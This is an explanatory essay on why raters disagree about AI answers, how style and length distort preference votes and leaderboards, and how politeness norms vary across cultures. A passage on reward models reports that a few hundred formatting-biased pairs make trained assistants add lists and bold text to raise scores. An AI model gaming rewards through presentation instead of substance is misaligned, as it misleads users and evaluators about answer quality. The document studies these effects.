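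Style is a common cause of disagreement, so developers have good reason to look at it first when raters disagree. But they can't tell whether a component of helpfulness is a matter of taste by counting disagreements, because a dispute about a dose of paracetamol and one about the length of an answer can produce the same pair of ratings.

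## What a disagreement between raters can mean

Someone asks an assistant, "How do I keep bread fresh for a week?" One answer, two sentences long, says to keep the loaf in a sealed bag at room temperature and freeze whatever the user won't eat within two days. The other is a cheerful five-step list that starts with putting the bread in the fridge. Of ten raters asked which answer is more helpful, seven pick the short one and three pick the list.

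Suppose three raters prefer an answer that says to keep bread fresh in the fridge, and the other raters prefer one that advises against it. The three may have made a mistake, because starch recrystallises faster in the cold and the bread goes stale sooner. But a fridge also slows mould, so they were right if they took "fresh" to mean free of mould. They may also have taken "helpful" to mean encouraging, liked that the answer used a list, or had no preference and picked one anyway.

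| Why the three chose the list | Test | Result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error: they believe a fridge keeps bread soft | Show them evidence, or let raters discuss the answers | They switch |
| Different reading of the prompt: they were thinking of mould | Say what the user wants | They switch |
| Different reading of the criterion: they took "helpful" to mean encouraging | Clarify the guideline | They switch |
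| No real preference: they clicked on the left-hand answer | Ask again later, reword the question or reverse the order | Their choices change |
| Taste: they like lists | Correct the list, so that both answers give the same advice | They still choose the list |

### Raters with no real preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They divide raters' responses into four categories:

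- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the circumstances.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a confusing task or a rater who didn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled.

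Researchers can test a rater's consistency by asking the same question again later, asking it in different words, reversing the order of the answers, or checking whether the rater takes a similar position on related items.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which one person scored an identical answer at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classed one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced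 or evasive. These shares depend on the researchers' view of which topics people could plausibly care about.

The rewording test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17 per cent of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

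In the paper, removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The difference between the two groups was therefore systematic, and a larger sample would not have removed it.

But this result doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. The researchers called people inconsistent if their scores varied widely among prompts about the same type of harm, compared with random sets of prompts. Someone who thinks some questions about drugs are innocent and others are dangerous could look inconsistent on this measure. In a simulation with panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels included only consistent raters, and on 11 when they included only inconsistent ones. The headline figure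 may combine both counts. Since the dataset has 150 prompts, removing inconsistent raters may have changed nearer 11 per cent of the verdicts. The raters were also all based in the United States, and they judged the harmfulness of prompts, not the helpfulness of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

By their estimate, repeating 5 per cent of the items to check for consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. Developers can't easily avoid inconsistency by recruiting different people, because age, education, politics and personality barely predicted it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites another study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks.

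### Different readings of the question

Consistency tests can't detect when raters understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third practical. Each could give the same verdict when shown the same response again, while answering a different question from the others.

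Raters can also disagree because the prompt leaves out details about the user. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?", whose best answer changes if the user has high blood pressure. They had language models write follow-up questions and answers that supplied such details, then asked people to compare assistants' answers with or without these details. Adding them raised agreement between human raters by about 3 to 5 percentage points, changed which of two models did better in some comparisons, and made raters less likely to justify their choice by style.

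Raters who received the details also had to check whether each answer satisfied them before voting, and this checklist may account for some of that improvement. The details could also include the length or tone the user wanted, which removes disagreements about taste by telling every rater what to prefer. Even so, most of the original disagreement remained.

Experts also disagree when information is missing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Even when the evidence is uncertain, physicians can agree that the AI should say so.

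Developers can find unclear guidelines by running a pilot. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 samples to find missing rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label each item. The paper argues that the remaining disagreements didn't come from unclear guidelines, because all five people gave different labels in only about 1 per cent of cases. That is weak evidence, since if three raters took "helpful" to mean informative and two took it to mean encouraging, they would split three to two, not five ways.

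### Showing evidence and letting raters discuss

The most direct way to test whether raters are mistaken is to show them evidence. The three raters are mistaken if they see that a slice from the fridge is harder than one from the sealed bag and still say the fridge keeps bread soft. If they accept the result but still choose the list, they care about something other than softness.

Discussion can bring out evidence that only some raters have, but it works best on certain kinds of disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was, and measured each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. On the tenth of items that people found most ambiguous, adding context reduced their uncertainty by 21 per cent for words and 26 per cent for comments. On the tenth with the most disagreement,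 guidelines that came out of group discussion reduced disagreement by 22 and 11 per cent. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2 and 4 per cent, perhaps because some people who had been unsure became surer of opposite views.

Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the minority was wrong. A rater who likes lists might give in to seven people who don't, without learning anything about the topic. The reasons people give can also mislead. In the study *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped their choices. Some people then justified the answer they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

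### Enforcing one guideline or inviting raters' own views

Developers can decide in advance how much disagreement they want. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation prescriptive when raters must apply one set of rules and descriptive when they give their own views. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

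| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement, and people who received it seemed to rely on their own views. Raters who are asked only to pick the "more helpful" answer probably do much the same.

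When raters follow detailed guidelines, a split vote means that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules were unclear, so developers can investigate and fix the problem. When raters give their own views, a split may reflect a real difference of opinion or a careless click, and developers have no official answer to check it against. Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they warn that failing to choose one produces data that neither records people's different views nor applies one view consistently.

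For the bread answers, a developer could use both by having raters check the advice against a guideline that explains what a fridge does to bread, then say which layout they prefer. A guideline that favoured short answers would also produce agreement about layout, but only because raters who like lists would have to vote against them.

Strict definitions can raise agreement between raters and still make the data worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a project that classified television programmes by how violent they were. Its strict definitions produced high agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll recommend strict rules for things people can observe directly, such as how often a name appears in a document,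 and keeping the disagreement where people have to draw on their own beliefs.

### Asking which answers are acceptable

A rater who has to choose between two answers may be happy with both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore asked people in Malaysia to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, and told them they could accept all, some or none. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. A system that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the other acceptable ones.

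For 85 of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted each of two or more answers. This shows that participants accepted many answers, but not that they agreed about which ones. They accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced about 86 such prompts. Individual behaviour is better evidence, because in 70 per cent of cases a participant accepted more than one answer, where a forced choice would have recorded a single winner.

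The study had only 20 participants, and its prompts came from Malaysian online discussions of topics such as religion, language and privacy, on which people are especially likely to find several answers reasonable. Participants were also told that there was no single correct answer. This approach would not make sense for a question about a paracetamol dose, because three people can all accept a dangerous answer.

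Some of these disagreements may come from raters reading a question differently, rather than from differences in values or taste. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Depending on how the question is read, the correct answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

It would still be useful to have the raters judge whether each bread answer is acceptable. If all ten accept both, the three who prefer the list lose little when they get the short answer. If those three find the short answer unacceptable, they lose much more, but the vote is still seven to three.

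### Testing the seven-to-three vote

Suppose the developer now runs the tests on the ten raters, one after another. The numbers are invented.

| Test | What happens | Short answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | | 7 | 3 |
| Ask again with the order reversed | One rater picks the left-hand answer both times, and the developer sets that rater's votes aside | 6 | 3 |
| Say that the user wants soft bread for sandwiches | One rater had been thinking of mould, and switches | 7 | 2 |
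| Tell raters to put accuracy before encouragement | One rater knew the fridge was a bad idea but liked the cheerful tone, and switches | 8 | 1 |
| Show what a fridge does to bread | The last rater switches | 9 | 0 |
| Replace the fridge step, so that both answers give the same advice, and ask which one each rater would rather receive | Four raters like the corrected list better | 5 | 4 |

A developer would have been wrong to conclude that the three original dissenters chose the list because they like lists, or that the nine-to-nil vote against it meant nobody likes lists. Four raters did like lists, but they had either voted against this one because of its advice or changed their minds when they learned more.

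Real results would be much noisier. If raters repeated their verdicts only 68 per cent of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about three of the ten would switch even without new evidence, so one rater switching after seeing evidence means very little. The developer would need many more raters, and a comparison group that votes again without new information.

### Whether any test separates taste from error

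Consistency tests help to show whether a rater has a view, but not whether the view is a matter of taste. A rater who firmly holds the mistaken belief about the fridge will choose the list again next week, whichever answer comes first and however the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues would class that as a genuine preference. Someone's taste in layout, by contrast, may change from day to day.

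The causes of disagreement also overlap. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which lack the information needed to interpret them, from polyphonic ones, whose meaning is clear but which people can validly judge in different ways. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ over whether it is hate speech. "Wow, they are such a great community" is both ambiguous and polyphonic, because it may be sarcastic, and people who agree that it is may still differ over how bad that makes it. Xu and Jurgens add that people's backgrounds can influence how they read an ambiguous text. A baker and somebody who once got ill from mouldy bread might read "fresh" differently, so ambiguity can't be fully separated from differences between raters.

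Statistical methods face the same difficulty. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove unreliable labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. It recovered the right labels better than traditional methods on synthetic data with known answers. But a rater whose taste is unusual for their group could look much like a careless one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) instead defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions. This definition is sensible, but people can't always report their reasons accurately, as the swapped choices showed. Even among physicians applying written criteria, most disagreement remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context had a clear effect but accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation.

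Developers often can't tell why a particular person voted as they did. But whether a component is a matter of taste doesn't depend on the vote, so the tests only have to show which component the raters disagreed about. If the tests can't show that, developers can still check the advice against the facts, however people voted, and keep every rater's opinion of the layout.

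## How style affects judgements of correctness

In the last bread test, the developer corrected the list and then asked raters which layout they would rather receive. This test only works if raters can judge the advice and the layout separately, and often they can't. A tidy list with bold headings looks like it was written by someone who knows about bread, so a rater who likes the layout may also believe the advice. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's opinion of other qualities they haven't checked.

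### Long answers with errors and short answers without them

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested judges on answers, some of which contained deliberate flaws. GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some were correct, while others had factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and doing "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

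The judges were 377 crowd workers, two language models, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. They compared answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which convert a gap in scores into a probability of winning, much like the Bradley-Terry formula. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time.

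| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1,074 | 1,137 | 1,415 |
| Spelling mistakes only, 100 words | 1,041 | 1,138 | 1,213 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 |
| Bad grammar only, 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 |
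| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 |

The crowd workers rated the short correct answers below long answers with several major errors. Even when both answers were long, the ratings imply that they would choose the correct one over the one with major errors only 59 per cent of the time. The experts marked answers down heavily for major errors, but still rated a long answer with one minor error well above a short correct one. GPT-4 rated answers with major errors above answers whose only fault was bad grammar.

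Preferring longer answers is partly reasonable, because a 50-word answer about stress covers less. Carelessness may explain part of the crowd's indifference to errors. Their ratings stayed close to 1,000, as they would with random clicking, and they agreed with the experts barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08). But random clicking can't explain why the crowd rated the longer version higher for all six kinds of answer.

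Unlike these crowd workers, Arena's voters write their own prompts, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found a similar tolerance of errors in about 5,200 of their votes. The researchers compared the two answers on 29 properties, counting words to measure length and having GPT-4-Turbo assess the others, such as friendliness and freedom from errors. They then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it was better on one property and equal on the rest. An answer with fewer minor errors had a 49 per cent chance of winning, which is no advantage. The figure was 52 per cent for moderate errors and 63 per cent for severe ones. Voters also tended to dislike answers that admitted their limits, though some of these were probably refusals.

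The votes are from 2023, and the researchers who checked GPT-4-Turbo's work agreed with only 85 per cent of the errors it listed. Still, the result is easy to believe. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a small mistake in the reply.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji proposed that judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of combining them in one rating. This improved GPT-4's judgements. With a single rating, GPT-4 had put long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, by 1,206 to 1,096. When it judged only accuracy, the short correct answers led by 1,158 to 993, and answers with major errors fell below those with bad grammar.

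Asking about accuracy separately helped because GPT-4 could already find many of the errors. Wu and Aji read its explanations and found that it sometimes identified an answer's factual errors but still preferred that answer to a short correct one. It was giving the errors too little weight, and when asked only about accuracy, it doesn't have to weigh them against anything else.

The crowd workers, by contrast, either didn't know the facts or didn't check them, and asking them about accuracy separately doesn't fix that. When they rated accuracy alone, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955.

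The accuracy ratings also show a halo effect. The long and short versions of the correct answer were both free of errors, but the crowd rated the long one as more accurate, by 1,056 to 963. The experts did the same, by 1,180 to 1,040, though they made only 200 comparisons in all, so their figures are rough. Some judges may have counted missing information as inaccuracy. GPT-4 rated factually correct answers with bad grammar 182 points lower for accuracy than well-written correct ones. Even when accuracy is rated separately, the ratings can therefore still reflect length and polish.

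### How style control works

A voting site that records only one verdict per comparison has to use statistics to separate style from substance afterwards. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control for this purpose in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) explains the method.

The ordinary ranking gives each model a score, s, and predicts a vote from the gap between two scores. Style control adds a term for the difference between the two answers. With length alone, the formula is:

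P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference in length, and g is the strength of length's effect on votes. The regression estimates g from the votes at the same time as it estimates the models' scores. The difference is proportional:

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, so d is about 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but d is 0.33.

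Suppose model X writes answers twice as long as model Y's and beats it 60 per cent of the time. Without style control, the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the regression gives g a value of 0.9, length accounts for 0.9 × 0.33, or 0.30. That leaves a gap of 0.11, so the adjusted scores predict that X would win only 53 per cent of the time if the two wrote answers of the same length.

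The regression can estimate g because the length of a model's answers varies. X has the same score in every contest, so if it beats Y more often when its answer is longer relative to Y's, the formula attributes the difference to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added similar terms for the number of headers, bold passages and list items, and found that length mattered most.

### How the rankings moved

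With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest version of ChatGPT.

Arena later added sentiment control, which counts emoji and uses a language model to sort each answer's tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. With this control, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 per cent of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Those users asked for a harsh tone, so adjusting for tone removes some of the credit for following their instructions.

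Developers have an incentive to build models that win votes this way. Meta had customised the experimental Llama model "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena added the publicly released version to the site and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, for which people compare two answers in the middle of their own conversations. An answer won 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The table shows how several models' ranks changed when Scale AI applied its controls. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

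| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text and gained when Scale AI controlled for formatting.

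People also favoured answers that took longer to load. Hardly anyone enjoys waiting, so this is unlikely to be a matter of taste. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more thorough thinking, which would be another halo effect. But a model may also take longer to produce a better answer, and the votes can't distinguish the two explanations.

Arena now seems to apply style control to most of its rankings by default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 it switched the leaderboard for assistants that search the web to the ordinary formula, without style control, because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere, and the changelog lists no later change to that policy up to 26 October 2026. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases it had found in comparisons that interrupt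 an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

### How reward models pick up a preference for formatting

Style effects can grow when developers train on preference data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied how much biased data it takes to skew a reward model. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had that formatting.

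They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting, and the two answers in each pair again differed only in that formatting. A model unaffected by formatting would score the formatted answer higher 50 per cent of the time.

| Training data | Favours the answer with bold text | Favours the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| No formatted answers | 57.5% | 51% |
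| 0.35% biased pairs added | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% biased pairs added | 88% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference. Assistants trained with the reward models began to write more bold text and more lists, even with the one that had seen no formatted answers. Adding bullet points is an easier way to raise a score than improving the content, so training tends to exploit any such preference.

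Deleting all the formatted answers removed 57 per cent of the training pairs and lowered the reward model's scores on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues got better results by splitting the reward into two scores and training one of them not to vary with the number of bold words or list items. This cut the preference for bold text from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little loss on RewardBench.

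Arena has begun to use a reward model itself. AutoEval, dated 30 July 2026 in Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), ranks new models before many people have voted on them. It uses a reward model trained on millions of earlier votes, and Arena reports that AutoEval's rankings correlate at more than 0.98 with those from live votes. A reward model that predicts votes this well has probably also learned any halo effects that influence them.

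### Whether style effects are a bias

Many researchers treat these effects as bias. Zhang and colleagues call a reward model unbiased if it scores two answers equally when they differ only in formatting, and Scale AI describes its controls as a way to measure "core model capabilities". The opposing view is that style should count because a clear layout helps people read an answer. Arena writes, "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." On this view, if readers like lists, a reward model that gives lists no credit misses part of what they want.

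Under the rule of holding the information fixed, a preference between answers that differ only in bold text is mostly taste, which supports this second view. The right target is then 50 per cent only if users are evenly divided.

Raters' votes can be evidence of which style they like without being evidence of which answer is correct. Suppose ten raters prefer an answer about bread that is formatted as a list and says a fridge keeps bread soft. Their votes are good evidence that they like the layout, so a developer who wants to please them should use lists. But the votes aren't evidence that a fridge keeps bread soft, and a developer who treats them that way is making a mistake, even if the raters were sincere.

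Style control can't make this distinction, because it estimates a single effect for length, and several different causes contribute to it:

| Why longer answers win more votes | What a ranking of helpfulness should do |
|---|---|
| Voters enjoy reading a fuller answer | Count it, as taste |
| Voters assume that a longer answer is more accurate | Discard it, as a halo effect |
| The longer answer includes something the user needs | Count it, as substance |
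| A model writes more when it knows the subject well | Count the knowledge, but not the length |

Style control can remove real differences in quality along with the effects of style, while the ordinary ranking keeps both. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, which arises because their analysis is observational. They give the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes its answers longer and can also make them better. If the regression attributes the improvement to length, the model will lose credit for careful reasoning.

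They hope to run randomised trials. In one design, voters would see the same answer laid out in two ways and say which version they would rather receive and which is more accurate. The first question would measure taste. Because both versions would make the same claims, any consistent lead on accuracy would be a halo effect. The trial would also have to include wrong answers, because the greatest danger is that good formatting hides an error.

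### Checking the claims directly

On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that leaves the influence of style in the human votes and measures accuracy separately. For a sample of contests, Arena extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena then combines these results with the human votes, giving factuality a weight of 25 per cent.

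Arena used search agents to check more than two million claims. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their human preference scores, and most of the models voters liked best fell in the rankings as factuality was given more weight. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest were generally more factual. This fits the evidence that people don't reliably vote for accuracy, though the search agents also make mistakes.

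The audit also suggests that longer answers tend to contain more mistakes, a drawback voters can easily miss. In ordinary chat, answers averaged five checkable claims, and 87 per cent of all claims were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have a 50 per cent chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with ten would have a 75 per cent chance. A user can still reasonably prefer the longer answer.

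Arena describes its checks as pedantic, so many of these mistakes are probably trivial, but an average counts trivial and serious mistakes equally. Suppose an answer to Colin makes nine true statements about paracetamol and then wrongly gives the daily limit as eight grams. It scores 90 per cent, while an answer that makes four true statements, including the right limit, but gets the year of the drug's introduction wrong scores 80 per cent. Deciding how to weigh a dangerous error against a harmless one is part of setting the rules for combining scores.

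The factuality ranking remains an option that users have to select under a menu called "Corrections". Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this ranking and style control both address the worry that people will choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented. Style control estimates how much presentation influenced the vote, while the factuality ranking is based on errors found in the answers. The factuality ranking is therefore a better guide to correctness, but it does not change the votes themselves, including those from people who thought the longer answer was more accurate.

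## How preferred directness, politeness and formality vary between groups

Style control estimates a single effect of length and a single effect of tone for all voters. But a reply that seems friendly to one reader can seem rude to another, partly because they grew up with different conventions. Linguists began comparing those conventions long before chatbots existed, mostly by studying how people make requests.

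They separate three qualities that are easy to confuse:

- Directness is how plainly a speaker states a purpose. "Clean the kitchen" is direct, while "You've been busy in here, haven't you?" only hints at the same request.
- Formality is how much distance or rank the wording marks. "Dear Professor Smith" is more formal than "Hi, Judith".
- Politeness is the use of language to stay on good terms with people and avoid offending them.

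A sentence can be formal and direct ("Professor Smith, your report is late") or informal and indirect. Whether it is also polite depends on what the listener expects.

### How people ask for things in different languages

In the 1980s, the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project used questionnaires to compare requests and apologies in several languages. Linguists in this field call a request conventionally indirect if it uses a stock form such as "Could you...?", which is literally a question about ability but people understand as a request.

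In *Australian English Requests*, CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises a project in which about 90 per cent of requests in Australian English were indirect. That was more than in American English, Hebrew, Canadian French or Argentinian Spanish. A typical Australian request to someone who has left a mess in a shared kitchen is "Would you please clean up the mess you've made?" Australians also liked softening phrases such as "I was wondering if you could possibly". Hebrew speakers are more comfortable stating plainly what they want, and many take plain speaking as a sign of honesty and friendliness.

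CARLA adds that the figures don't mean Australians are more polite. Where most people ask directly, a direct request isn't a sign of annoyance, but an Australian who hears one may think the speaker is cross.

Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, notes that conventionally indirect requests were the most common type in every language the project studied, and hints were the rarest. The languages differed in how often people used each form, but direct requests were normal for some speakers of every language. The project concentrated on Western languages, though, and what people write on a questionnaire may differ from what they say in conversation.

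An assistant mostly answers requests instead of making them, so these results are only indirect evidence of what users want from it. People may also not want an assistant to talk the way they do. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which users valued polite assistants but often wrote bluntly to them to save time.

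### Writing to a Japanese supervisor

Conventions matter most when an assistant writes for someone other than the user. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) used three different prompts to have GPT-4.5 translate five work emails from American English into Japanese. In each email, an employee wrote to a supervisor, for instance to ask for a deadline extension or decline an after-hours event. Fifty native Japanese speakers were then asked to imagine being the supervisor and rate the translations from 1 to 7.

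| Prompt | How the email addressed the supervisor | Appropriate tone | Willingness to go along with the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this email | First name with a general honorific | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| The same, plus who is writing to whom and a request for a polite tone | Family name with a general honorific | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| The same, plus an account of Japanese business etiquette | Family name with a job title | 5.83 | 5.64 |

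Most of the improvement in tone came from telling the model who would read the email. The etiquette lesson added 0.11 points, which could be chance. Directness, the quality most often used to contrast American and Japanese manners, hardly varied between prompts. The model changed names, pronouns and apologies instead.

The gain of 0.31 points is small compared with the differences between raters. Their scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.8, so two raters picked at random would typically be almost a point apart. Some of that gap probably comes from some people scoring more generously than others, but the gap still suggests that Japanese readers disagree about the right tone.

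Like Colin's job application, the email has to suit the person who receives it. An employee who has never met the supervisor and can't ask what they prefer has good reason to rely on what is usual in Japanese offices. An assistant talking to its own user is in a better position because it can ask.

The translations also show that manners and content are hard to separate across languages. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock and replies, "It is possible." A colleague who shares the convention understands this as doubt, while an American may understand it as a yes. An assistant has to word the answer differently for each of them to convey the same information.

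In the request for an extension, the American explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. The translation made with the etiquette prompt added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as ordinary humility. But if the supervisor takes it literally, the American has admitted to a mistake they never mentioned in the original email.

### Preferences from 75 countries

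Three large datasets record or simulate what people in different countries want from assistants, though they contain much more about values than about manners.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, with samples roughly matched to the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. Each then held about six conversations, two on any subject, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep within 50 words so that length would affect the scores less.

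The models' rankings varied by region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. These shifts are hard to interpret, because even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings. Groups also raised different subjects. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. A model might therefore do better with one group because it handled that group's subjects better.

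Participants in the survey largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an assistant should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the spread was nearly twice as wide.

Kirk and colleagues also found that answers scored higher if they were longer or ended with a question, and lower if they contained phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But the features they tested, which included refusals, explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

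### When all the answers are alike

A preference dataset can show only people's preferences among the answers it offers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed how much this limit can hide. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, one answer might draw on religious faith and another on the idea that healing takes time.

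The researchers placed people on two scales that sociologists use to compare countries, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial number fell into each of the four combinations. The 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and the range of their scores covered only 41 per cent of people's scores.

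Developers usually collect candidate answers by running one or more models several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. The answers differ far more in wording than in values. A set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent.

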